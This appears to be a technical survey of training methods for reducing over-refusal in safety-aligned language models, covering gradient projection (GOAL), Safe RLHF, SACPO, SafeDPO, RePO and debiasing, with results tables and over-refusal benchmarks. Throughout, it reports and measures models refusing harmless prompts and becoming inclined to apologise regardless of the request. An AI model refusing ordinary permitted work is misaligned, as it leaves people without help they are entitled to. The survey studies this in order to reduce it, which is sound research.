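### How harmful prompts push harmless ones toward refusal

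*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) asks why a model still refuses harmless prompts when its training data contain correct answers to them. The paper's method, GOAL, trains the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and on benign-sensitive and ordinary prompts paired with helpful answers. The model learns by imitating these responses (supervised fine-tuning), not from preference pairs.

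Each training example has a gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters. The gradients from harmful prompts were very similar, while those from the other two groups were more scattered. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten directions accounted for 78 percent of the total squared size of the harmful gradients.

The concentration may arise because refusals all use similar words. To test this, Chen and colleagues paired ordinary prompts with the same refusals, and the ten main directions then held 57 percent. With helpful answers to those prompts, they held 29 percent. The shared wording therefore explains part of the concentration, and the combination of harmful prompts and refusals adds to it. More varied refusals might reduce the wording effect, but the researchers did not test that.

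When many gradients point the same way, their effects add up, and they can spill over to prompts that look similar. Let m be the log-probability of refusing a benign-sensitive prompt minus that of answering it helpfully. After a small step of size η on the harmful prompts, m changes by about

η × (g_refuse − g_help) · ḡ

Here ḡ is the average harmful gradient, and g_help and g_refuse are the gradients for the same benign-sensitive prompt paired with a helpful answer and with a refusal. The dot product measures how closely two gradients align. If ḡ aligns more with g_refuse than with g_help, training the model to refuse the house question also makes it more likely to refuse the balloon question.

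Chen and colleagues proved that, for small enough steps, m rises if the effect within the ten directions outweighs the effect outside them. This condition held for 70 to 84 percent of the benign-sensitive prompts they checked in three models. The formula only roughly predicted changes after a full-sized step, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.37 between predicted and actual changes. They don't claim that this is the only cause of over-refusal.

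A simple classifier reading Llama-2-7B's internal states was worse at telling harmful prompts from benign-sensitive ones at layer 29 of 32 than at layer 13. It ranked a harmful prompt above a benign-sensitive one 86 percent of the time at layer 13 (chance is 50 percent), but only 68 percent of the time at layer 29.

### GOAL's two remedies

The first remedy removes the shared refusal directions from the benign-sensitive gradients:

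1. Compute a gradient for each of the 200 harmful training examples.
2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to find the ten largest, and store them as the columns of a matrix V.
3. During training, replace each benign-sensitive gradient g with g − VVᵀg, which has no component in those ten directions.
4. Leave the harmful and ordinary gradients unchanged.

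For about 70 to 76 percent of the benign-sensitive prompts, a step toward the helpful answer along these ten directions would have raised the probability of refusing more than that of answering. Removing the part that lies along these directions from the gradients that teach the model to help avoids the problem, and the rest still lowers the loss.

This remedy doesn't stop harmful examples from pushing benign-sensitive prompts toward refusal, because the harmful examples' gradients stay the same. Chen and colleagues measured the average value of m on held-out prompts and found that ordinary fine-tuning on the three groups accounted for 83 to 92 percent of its total drop, while the projection accounted for the rest.

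The second remedy is a contrastive loss, weighted at 0.1 in the update, that trains the model's final layer to represent harmful prompts similarly to one another and differently from benign-sensitive prompts. Both remedies update only a block of middle layers, such as layers 12 to 22 in Llama-2-7B. On that model, fine-tuning took 9.5 minutes with or without GOAL, and finding the ten directions took another 2.2 minutes.

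### Results on four models

The training set had only 500 examples, of which 200 were harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 benign-sensitive. Plain fine-tuning on it therefore tests fixed data proportions of 40, 40 and 20 percent. The first five columns of results show the percentage of harmless prompts the model answered, and the last two show the percentage of harmful prompts that got a safe response. OKTest and CoCoNot supplied no training examples. JBB is JailbreakBench, which has 100 prompts, and STL combines four sets of harmful prompts, 516 in all.

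| Model | Training | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | PHTest | OKTest | CoCoNot | JBB | STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | None | 69.8 | 62.3 | 86.0 | 64.0 | 76.5 | 90 | 97.5 |
| Gemma 7B | Plain | 80.9 | 58.1 | 85.3 | 74.7 | 81.0 | 96 | 97.7 |
| Gemma 7B | GOAL | 92.0 | 70.1 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 88.1 | 97 | 98.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 80.0 | 26.5 | 55.0 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 96 | 99.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Plain | 89.8 | 66.0 | 91.0 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 96 | 97.9 |
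| Llama 2 7B | GOAL | 95.1 | 77.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 90.2 | 96 | 98.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 75.1 | 20.0 | 65.0 | 72.0 | 68.1 | 96 | 99.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | Plain | 89.8 | 59.0 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 97 | 99.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | GOAL | 92.9 | 73.0 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 88.9 | 97 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 96.0 | 84.4 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 93.9 | 97 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Plain | 96.9 | 86.0 | 94.6 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 98 | 99.6 |
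| Qwen3 8B | GOAL | 98.7 | 86.1 | 96.9 | 99.0 | 95.8 | 98 | 99.5 |

Averaged over the five harmless sets, plain fine-tuning with fixed data proportions achieved about four-fifths of GOAL's improvement on the Llama models. On Gemma it achieved less than a third, and it also increased refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. Qwen3 already answered most of the harmless prompts, so neither method had much to improve.

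Both remedies raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts that Llama 2 7B answered, from 66 percent after plain fine-tuning to 69 percent with the contrastive loss alone, 72 percent with the projection alone and 77 percent with both. The projection's effect depended on which directions it removed. Removing ten random directions instead lowered the rate to 60 percent, and removing the main directions of the ordinary prompts lowered it to 51 percent.

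GOAL also outperformed ACTOR, which adjusts a single layer to suppress refusals and was the strongest competing method on average. Over five training runs, GOAL's lead was statistically significant on 13 of the 15 combinations of harmless test and model, excluding Qwen3. Human graders rated 200 responses per method on Llama 2 7B and found 76 percent of GOAL's both compliant and useful, compared with 70 percent for ACTOR and 66.5 percent for plain fine-tuning. General ability stayed within about a point of the original models.

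All four models are small, and most of the prompts are in English. Half of the benign-sensitive training examples come from OR-Bench-Hard and the other half from XSTest and PHTest, so results on OKTest and CoCoNot are better evidence of how GOAL handles unfamiliar prompts.

### Lowering the weight of harmful examples

If harmful gradients cause the problem, the obvious response is to shrink them. In their Appendix R, Chen and colleagues multiplied the harmful loss by 0.75 or 0.5 and left the other two losses unchanged. The table shows the results on Llama 2 7B in percent. The second column gives the harmful group's share of the objective, calculated from the 500 examples, and the third averages the five harmless sets.

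| Training | Harmful share | Harmless prompts answered | Safe on JBB | Safe on STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 | 85.5 | 96 | 97.9 |
| Harmful weight 0.75 | 33 | 86.9 | 91 | 93.6 |
| Harmful weight 0.5 | 25 | 87.5 | 86 | 87.8 |
| GOAL's projection only | 40 | 87.4 | 95 | 98.1 |

Halving the weight on the harmful group raised the score on harmless prompts by 2 points and lowered the score on each safety test by 10. Unsafe responses on STL rose from 11 to 63. XSTest compliance didn't change, so the extra weight on the other groups didn't help with those questions. The projection gained about as much on harmless prompts with almost no loss of safety.

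This is a single experiment on one older model, and it didn't include a run that raised only the benign-sensitive weight. Still, its result is consistent with Xue and colleagues' finding that many refusals remained when harmless data had more weight than harmful data.

### What weights can't fix

To see why, suppose a harmful pair and a benign-sensitive pair each have a gradient of length 1, and the gradients partly oppose each other, with a dot product of −0.5. A small training step with learning rate η lowers the harmful loss by η(w_harmful − 0.5 w_sensitive) and the benign-sensitive loss by η(w_sensitive − 0.5 w_harmful). The table gives these changes in units of η.

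| Harmful weight | Benign-sensitive weight | Change in harmful loss | Change in benign-sensitive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.20 | −0.70 |

The sum of the two losses falls by 0.5 whatever the weights are, compared with 1 if the dot product of the gradients were zero. The weights determine which group's loss falls less because of the conflict, but only a change in the gradients can reduce the conflict itself. The same is true of the weights that GR-DPO adjusts during training. The conflict can fade as the model learns to respond to intent.

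GOAL's findings come from imitation training, so applying them to DPO is an inference, but there is reason to expect something similar. For a benign-sensitive pair, DPO's margin h is the drop in m since training began. If steps on harmful pairs raise m, they lower h and raise the benign-sensitive loss, so the two groups' gradients oppose each other as in the calculation.

This could make the conflict easier to detect in DPO. In imitation training, the benign-sensitive loss depends only on the helpful answer, so it can fall even as refusals become more likely. That may be why PCGrad, a general method that removes the conflicting part of two gradients only when they oppose each other, did no better on average than plain fine-tuning in Chen and colleagues' tests. PCGrad might have more to correct in DPO.

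However, each harmful pair in DPO also trains the model away from a compliant response, and compliant responses vary far more than refusals do. The harmful gradients might therefore be less concentrated, and ten directions might not capture them. Before tuning any weights, a developer could check this by computing gradients for a few hundred pairs from each group and measuring how often they oppose each other.

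## A safety constraint as the alternative

A developer who fixes the group weights by hand learns how much harm those weights allow only after training and testing the model. With a safety constraint, the developer instead sets a limit on harm in advance, and training adjusts the weight on harm while making the model as helpful as it can within that limit.

### Safe RLHF and its multiplier

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this approach to language models. Crowdworkers ranked two responses separately by helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They agreed with one another on 69 percent of the helpfulness rankings and 67 percent of the harmlessness rankings, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

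The team then trained two models on these labels. The reward model scores helpfulness. The cost model scores harm, with positive scores for harmful responses and negative scores for safe ones. Its loss on a pair is

loss = −log σ(C_more − C_less) − log σ(s_more C_more) − log σ(s_less C_less)

Here C_more and C_less are the costs of the more and less harmful responses, and s is 1 for a response that labellers marked harmful and −1 for one they marked safe. The first term trains the model to rank the responses, and the other two set the boundary between safe and harmful at zero.

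Ideally, every response the language model writes would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ 0, where J_C = average cost + d

J_R is the average reward, and the developer sets d. A larger d makes the limit stricter. The method turns the problem into a game much like the one in GR-DPO:

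min_θ max_λ [−J_R + λ J_C], with λ ≥ 0

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on harm. It rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while the model meets it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, gives the update as

ln λ_new = ln λ + α λ J_C

where α is a step size and J_C comes from a moving average of recent costs. If λ = 1 and α = 0.1, a J_C of 2 raises λ to 1.22, and a J_C of −2 lowers it to 0.82. The training step divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so a multiplier of 1 gives helpfulness and harm equal weight, and a multiplier of 4 puts 80 percent of the weight on harm.

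Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model without safety training, and ran three rounds of the full procedure. Human labellers judged 53.1 percent of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.5 percent after the third round. The drop can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also added newly labelled data, and from the second round on they added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the previous model.

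A more direct test of the multiplier compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still balanced the two less well than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

The helpfulness results need more caution. Human raters found the final model much more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) report in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that the study measured helpfulness and safety on the same adversarial prompts. They noticed in early experiments that judges tend to rate safe models as more helpful on such prompts than people would. They add that Safe RLHF often produces models that refuse too much.

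Safe RLHF also offers no formal assurance that the finished model meets the limit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out. The cost model is one source of error. In the second and third rounds, it correctly classified only about 85 percent of test responses as safe or unsafe.

### Constraints on preference pairs

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and a reinforcement-learning stage. Several later methods drop some or all of these. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces one such method, C-DPO. According to Wachi and colleagues, C-DPO runs DPO repeatedly and updates the multiplier between runs.

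Wachi and colleagues' own method, SACPO, needs only two runs, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Let r be the reward for helpfulness and g a safety score, with higher values for safer responses. The best policy under the constraint gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref × e^((r + λg)/β) = [π_ref × e^(r/β)] × e^(λg/β)

The part in square brackets is, up to rescaling, the policy that training for helpfulness alone would produce. Developers can therefore train for helpfulness first, then use the result as the reference policy for a second DPO run on safety preferences:

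loss = −log σ((β/λ) h)

The margin h now measures the shift from the helpful model instead of from the original one. With a larger λ, the second run has to move the model further to reach the same loss. With β = 0.1, a loss of 0.31 requires a margin of 10 if λ = 1 and a margin of 40 if λ = 4.

SACPO doesn't adjust λ during training, because Wachi and colleagues found that measurements of a language model's safety are too noisy for that and repeated runs take a lot of compute. Instead, the developer tries several values of β/λ and tests the resulting models, which makes SACPO closer in practice to using fixed weights than to Safe RLHF. A variant that takes less compute trains one model with a deliberately large λ and averages its parameters with those of the helpful model. The developer can change the proportions of the average to get intermediate models without further training.

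The tests again used Alpaca-7B, but with separate prompts for helpfulness (129 harmless ones) and safety (83 adversarial ones). GPT-4 judged SACPO better than Safe RLHF on both. In theory, the order of the two training runs shouldn't matter, and the results were mostly similar either way. However, training for safety first gave noticeably different results at a β/λ of 0.01. Wachi and colleagues suspect that the model or the optimization caused the difference.

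SafeDPO makes do with a single run. Each pair has two extra labels that record whether each response is safe. *BSO* (2026) explains that SafeDPO uses them to flip any pair in which the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. The rest is DPO with an extra safety margin Δ, which applies only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. An offset like this usually enters the loss as

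loss = −log σ(βh − Δ)

With β = 0.1 and Δ = 2, the model would need a margin 20 larger to reach the same loss. *BSO* describes Δ as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the constrained objective.

For refusals, SafeDPO's flipping has much the same effect as the harmful group's rule that a safe response beats a harmful one. It does nothing for a pair with two unsafe responses. It also leaves benign-sensitive pairs unchanged if both responses are safe, so a helpful answer still beats a refusal when labellers preferred it. But if an overcautious labeller marks instructions for blowing up a balloon as unsafe, SafeDPO flips the pair and trains the model to refuse.

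Researchers continue to revise these methods. *Suan* (2026) aims to correct the direct approach to safety training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with one that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. That paper's own method, LARA, leaves the trained model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model is writing.

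### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

A limit on the average cost allows very safe responses to make up for harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is harmful.

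Harmless prompts make this worse. Suppose 18 percent of training prompts are harmful, as in the hypothetical training set, and responses to the others have an average cost of −5. The average cost on the harmful prompts could then be almost 23 without exceeding the limit. Adding more harmless prompts would allow an even higher average cost on the harmful ones.

RePO, the method that Peng and colleagues propose, goes back to the goal that Dai and colleagues gave up as impractical, a cost of zero or less on every response. It replaces each cost C with max(C, 0):

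min_θ max_λ [−J_R + β × (KL divergence from the reference policy) + λ × average of max(C, 0)]

Negative costs count as zero, so a cost of −10 can't offset a cost of 5. For a safe response, the training step uses only the reward. For an unsafe one, it combines reward and cost as Safe RLHF does. The penalty λ never falls during training, but the developer caps it to keep training stable.

To test for compensation, Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on prompts for which its average cost was already below the limit but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF did little to improve safety. Near the end of training, about a third of the model's responses in each batch were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with RePO.

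The next table compares the methods on two starting models. It shows the percentage of responses that the cost model and GPT-4 each classified as safe, on partly different prompts. The last column shows the change in the average reward model score.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0 | 23.7 | – |
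| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6 | 51.2 | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7 | 59.5 | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1 | 72.0 | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6 | 22.0 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7 | 45.9 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7 | 25.0 | +2.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5 | 68.6 | +0.16 |

On Llama, Safe RLHF met the limit easily, with an average cost of −6.92, yet 23 percent of its responses were unsafe. RePO was the safest by every measure. SACPO missed the limit on Llama, where Peng and colleagues reused the settings from the original SACPO paper. A multiplier tuned on one model may therefore allow far too much harm in another.

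The cost model that RePO and Safe RLHF trained against also judged the responses, which biases the results in favor of both methods. GPT-4 was a much stricter judge, but it also ranked RePO first.

RePO could also reduce over-refusal, although Peng and colleagues didn't test this. In another example with invented scores, a harmless question has two possible responses. A full answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2, and an apology has a reward of 0 and a cost of −8. With λ = 1, Safe RLHF scores the answer 3 + 2 = 5 and the apology 0 + 8 = 8, so it favours the apology. RePO gives neither response credit for being safer than necessary and scores them 3 and 0. This advantage depends on whether cost models give apologies lower costs than harmless answers.

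A simpler way to prevent compensation is to score each harmful response 1 and every other response 0, then average over the harmful prompts only. This average is the rate of harmful compliance, and it cannot fall below zero.

### One weak category behind a good average

A limit on harmful compliance can still allow complete failure in a small category of harmful prompts. A 5 percent limit, for example, would let a model answer every prompt in a category that makes up 5 percent of the harmful group.

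*Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025) checked for this in the published Safe RLHF and SACPO models. It used 4,488 adversarial prompts from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, and sorted the results into 16 broad categories. Two classifiers, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3, decided which responses were safe. The table shows percentages, and the average gives each category the same weight. The helpfulness column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to Alpaca-7B's on harmless prompts.

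| Model | Helpfulness | Safe, average of 16 categories (MD-Judge) | Safe, adult content (MD-Judge) | Safe, adult content (Llama Guard 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 50.0 | 46.5 | 29.9 | 52.0 |
| Safe RLHF, round 1 | 59.7 | 85.4 | 53.9 | 76.5 |
| Safe RLHF, round 2 | 40.3 | 96.7 | 77.9 | 94.1 |
| Safe RLHF, round 3 | 58.5 | 95.5 | 62.3 | 92.6 |
| SACPO | 68.2 | 91.6 | 55.9 | 78.9 |
| SACPO procedure with TSDI | 67.1 | 96.9 | 76.5 | 90.7 |

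SACPO scored 55.9 percent on adult content and between 88.2 and 98.5 percent in the other 15 categories. The second round of Safe RLHF did best on adult content but was less helpful than the model it started from.

Tran and colleagues couldn't have predicted the weak category from the data. The data had about as many adult examples as examples of other kinds, and their labels were no worse. Removing the 2 percent of pairs with the most doubtful labels made the model safer at the same settings but less helpful, so the trade-off was no better.

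The weakness may also be partly a matter of policy. In one of the adult prompts in the paper, the user asks the model how it feels about being tied up, and SACPO's answer stresses consent and trust. Some developers would put that prompt in the benign-sensitive group. The two classifiers' scores for SACPO on adult content differed by 23 points, which suggests that the boundary is unclear.

A developer can set a separate limit, with its own multiplier, for each clearly harmful category. Alternatively, the developer can use worst-group training on the categories. Both methods are noisy when the groups are small.

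### Safety training that favours apologies

Tran and colleagues also found direct evidence that safety training on preference pairs can cause refusals regardless of the prompt. They fed strings of random words to the model before and after SACPO's safety run and compared the scores it gave to each possible next word. The scores for words such as "no", "cannot", "sorry" and "unfortunately" rose far more than those for other words. Random strings contain no harmful request, so the model had become more inclined to refuse anything. The effect grew with λ and persisted after the researchers removed nearly 2,000 training pairs that began with words of refusal.

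Their remedy, TSDI, requires no further training. It measures the average shift in scores over 500 random strings, separately for each of the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of a response:

b_i = average of [scores after safety training − scores before], at position i

During generation, TSDI subtracts b_i from the model's scores at position i. For the model in the table, this raised the helpfulness win rate from 59 to 67 percent and kept safety high.

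The helpfulness tests used ordinary prompts, so they don't show how TSDI would affect responses to benign-sensitive ones. Some responses no longer opened with an apology but were still unhelpful. TSDI doesn't depend on SACPO's formula, so a developer could also try it on a model trained with GR-DPO.

### Adding a limit on refusals

These constraints all limit harm but not over-refusal, so a model that refuses every request would meet them. Only the helpfulness reward discourages refusal, and if few training prompts are benign-sensitive, refusing all of those barely lowers the average reward.

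The remedy is a second limit. Let H be the rate of harmful compliance and S the share of benign-sensitive prompts that the model refuses:

maximize J_R subject to H ≤ t_H and S ≤ t_S

where t_H and t_S are the highest rates the developer will accept. The training objective then has two multipliers:

−J_R + λ_H (H − t_H) + λ_S (S − t_S)

λ_S rises when the model refuses too many harmless questions, and λ_H rises when it answers too many harmful ones. This is close to setting group weights from measured failure rates, except that the multipliers don't have to sum to one. When the model meets both limits, both multipliers can shrink toward zero, so training can focus on improving general helpfulness.

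In reinforcement learning, a limit on refusals would require a classifier that recognizes them. With SACPO, the limit could be a third DPO run on benign-sensitive pairs. Wachi and colleagues state that their theory extends to several safety functions, but none of the experiments described here limited refusals.

Adding a limit on refusals also removes the guarantee that the limits can be met. The theory behind SACPO assumes that some policy meets the safety limit with room to spare, which is called the Slater condition. Wachi and colleagues argue that this condition is easy to meet because a model can always refuse anything that might be unsafe, but that no longer works if refusals are limited. There may be no model that meets both limits, and then at least one multiplier would keep rising.

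### How weights, limits and worst-group loss relate

Fixed weights, safety constraints and worst-group training seem like rival objectives, but in simple cases they can all lead to the same model. Let L_H be the loss on harmful prompts and L_S the loss on benign-sensitive ones. Suppose the best models available lie on the curve

√L_H + √L_S = 1

so that lowering one loss raises the other. The curve is invented, and the ordinary group is left out to keep the arithmetic short.

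Worst-group training minimizes the larger of the two losses, so it stops where they are equal. Each square root is then 0.5, and both losses are 0.25.

With fixed weights of 0.8 on harmful prompts and 0.2 on benign-sensitive prompts, the weighted loss is 0.8a² + 0.2(1 − a)², where a = √L_H. This is lowest at a = 0.2, so L_H = 0.04 and L_S = 0.64.

A developer who instead minimizes L_S subject to L_H ≤ 0.04 reaches the same point. The multiplier there is 4, because lowering L_H slightly from that point raises L_S by four times as much. This is equivalent to weighting L_H by 0.8 and L_S by 0.2.

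Worst-group training can also reach this point if the developer divides each loss by a chosen scale and minimizes the larger of L_H/0.04 and L_S/0.64. Both ratios are 1 at that point, and moving along the curve in either direction raises one of them.

| Objective | What the developer chooses | What training finds | L_H | L_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Both losses | 0.04 | 0.64 |
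| Limit on harm | L_H ≤ 0.04 | A multiplier of 4 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Worst group | Nothing | Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Worst group with scales | Scales of 0.04 and 0.64 | Weights on the scaled losses | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The methods match because worst-group training is itself a constrained problem: find the lowest t such that every group's loss is at most t. The group weights in GR-DPO are the multipliers for those limits. On a curve that bows toward the origin, like this one, every point is best for some set of weights, so the methods differ mainly in how the weights are found and what the developer has to specify.

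That choice matters when the curve moves and the developer keeps the same settings. For example, better data might shift the curve to √L_H + √L_S = 0.8, or harder prompts might shift it to √L_H + √L_S = 1.2.

| Objective | L_H and L_S, better data | L_H and L_S, harder prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.026 and 0.41 | 0.058 and 0.92 |
| Limit L_H ≤ 0.04 | 0.04 and 0.36 | 0.04 and 1.00 |
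| Worst group | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0.36 and 0.36 |
| Worst group with scales | 0.026 and 0.41 | 0.058 and 0.92 |

The limit keeps harm constant, so only the refusal rate changes, whereas the other objectives spread gains and losses across the groups. A developer with a firm safety requirement would prefer the limit, but should expect more refusals if the data are harder than planned.

Two limits can be impossible to meet together. If the developer requires L_H ≤ 0.04 and L_S ≤ 0.5, the square roots add up to at most 0.91, and no model on or above the original curve qualifies. Worst-group training with scales of 0.04 and 0.5 would still produce a model, with losses of 0.049 and 0.61, each 22 percent above its limit.

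Worst-group training without scales counts a loss the same in every group, but the two losses of 0.25 don't mean that the model's errors are equally frequent or serious. A developer who uses it on refusals therefore still has to judge how the groups differ and include that in the training, for example through scales, targets or a minimum weight for the harmful group.

### Where the match breaks down

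The match depends on the shape of the curve. If the curve instead bulges away from the origin, as with L_H² + L_S² = 1, weights of 0.8 on L_H and 0.2 on L_S lead to L_H = 0 and L_S = 1, a model that is safe only because it refuses. If the weight on L_H drops just below 0.5, the best point jumps to the other end, where L_H = 1 and L_S = 0. No fixed weights lead to a point in between. A limit of L_H ≤ 0.6 would still give L_H = 0.6 and L_S = 0.8, and the worst-group objective would give 0.71 for both.

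Those points may be hard to find, because Safe RLHF and GR-DPO search by adjusting weights, and here no weights would hold the model in the middle. Training might instead swing between refusing too much and complying too much. Wachi and colleagues warn that fixing λ in advance isn't always a safe substitute for a constraint. The mistake of assuming it is has been called the scalarization fallacy.

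In theory, this kind of bulge doesn't arise when a policy can give any probability to any response, the limit is on average harm, and the Slater condition holds. The constrained problem then has the same solution as one with the right fixed λ. Real models share parameters between prompts, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them. The guarantee may also fail when the limit applies to every response. Peng and colleagues note that such limits needn't satisfy the Slater condition, since the average of max(C, 0) can reach zero but never go below it. This is partly why they use a penalty that only grows.

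Imperfect optimization also causes differences. If the theory held exactly, a fixed weight close enough to the right multiplier would have matched Safe RLHF, but none of the seven that Dai and colleagues tried did. The weights may have been too far apart, or changing the weight during training may lead to a different model from holding it constant. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

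Like group weights, a limit on the training loss stops working when a model memorizes its training pairs. The model meets the limit easily and the multiplier falls toward zero, even if the model still answers harmful prompts it hasn't seen. The limit should therefore apply to the model's responses to held-out prompts.

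## Testing which model balances refusals best

As of late 2026, no study in the preprint literature appears to have trained a model on worst-group preference loss over harmful, benign-sensitive and ordinary prompts and compared it with fixed weights or a safety constraint. A developer who wants to know which method balances refusals best has to run the comparison, and small choices in the test can change which method performs best.

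### The closest comparisons so far

Jian and Yang come closest on method, since one version of TPO uses only group weighting. Besides the shifted tests described above, they tested on emotional-text preferences that matched the training data. Group weighting had a worst-group accuracy of 77.3 percent on Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 77.8 percent for DPO, and 87.0 percent on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 86.2 percent for DPO.

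*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) is the closest work on the refusal problem. The method keeps the model near a helpful but unsafe reference model. To limit both harm and over-refusal, it requires the probability of a refusal to stay above one threshold on every unsafe prompt and below another on every safe prompt. The paper compares a fixed penalty, a limit on the average, and separate limits for each training example, each with its own multiplier. The per-example limits resemble worst-group training in which every prompt is its own group.

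Such strict limits would let one mislabelled prompt distort training, so the method can also relax individual limits, with a penalty that grows with the square of the relaxation. Hounie and colleagues report that setting a limit for each example reduced the largest violations and mostly preserved performance. They did not use preference pairs or group weights.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, apply worst-case training to mixtures of objectives. Their model takes an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and training with reward models and reinforcement learning concentrates on the mixtures it currently handles worst. They report the best trade-offs on most of their tasks using about nine GPU hours, less than half the GPU time of the fastest alternative. But a fixed distribution concentrated on balanced mixtures was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness,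 though it failed for humour and helpfulness. Adaptive weights may therefore help less with refusals than with other trade-offs, although this experiment varied the objectives and not the groups of prompts.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) moves the worst-case objective out of training altogether and applies it while the model writes.

Two other studies measure refusals without using worst-group training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sorts prompts into the same three groups, which it calls toxic, seemingly toxic and normal. After ordinary safety training, its models rejected more than 20 percent of the seemingly toxic prompts, and this over-refusal appeared early in fine-tuning. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) compares how often imitation training, DPO and separate guard models lead to refusals of benign and harmful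 prompts. Its results for one model, Fanar, changed noticeably with the random seed.

### Tests of harmless prompts

XSTest pairs 250 harmless questions with 200 unsafe ones in similar wording, so a model can't score well by answering everything. The questions are handwritten. Its main fault is that it has become easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) note in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B answers nearly all 250 harmless questions properly.

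Published XSTest refusal rates also need checking. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives rates of 4.22 percent for Llama 3 8B and 0.44 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. These match 19 and 2 of the test's 450 prompts, but no whole number of its 250 safe prompts, so the rates may include the unsafe prompts.

OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, a hard subset of about 1,000 and 600 toxic prompts. Cui and colleagues made them in three steps:

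1. Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote about 2,000 toxic requests per category.
2. Mixtral rewrote each one as five prompts that sound harmful but should be safe to answer.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on each rewrite, and the majority decided whether to keep it. If they rejected a rewrite, a model without safety moderation answered it, and a harmless answer could still earn the prompt a place.

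The hard subset contains prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused.

The voting models passed 96 percent of the harmless prompts and wrongly passed 16 percent of the toxic ones. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 100 of 1,000 prompts are toxic, the vote passes 864 harmless prompts and 16 toxic ones, so 1.8 percent of the passed prompts are toxic.

The share of toxic prompts could be much larger in the hard subset, because it contains only prompts that three or more models refuse. For example, if three or more models refused half of the 16 toxic prompts and 5 percent of the 864 harmless ones (these rates are invented), the hard subset would have 8 toxic prompts and 43 harmless ones. About 16 percent of it would be toxic, and a model would lose points for correctly refusing those prompts. Before relying on small score differences, a developer should have people read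 the hard prompts that the compared models answer differently.

The FalseReject test set has 1,100 prompts in the same style as the training data described earlier. Some evaluations use only part of it, such as *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026), which used a balanced sample of 318 prompts.

### Judging partial help

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Cui and colleagues used this method on all 80,000 prompts and used GPT-4 on the smaller sets. On samples, the two methods' results differed by 2.4 percentage points for one version of GPT-3.5 and 1.2 for Llama 3 70B. But Xue and colleagues caution that keyword detection may miss well-judged refusals and give little information about how useful a borderline answer is.

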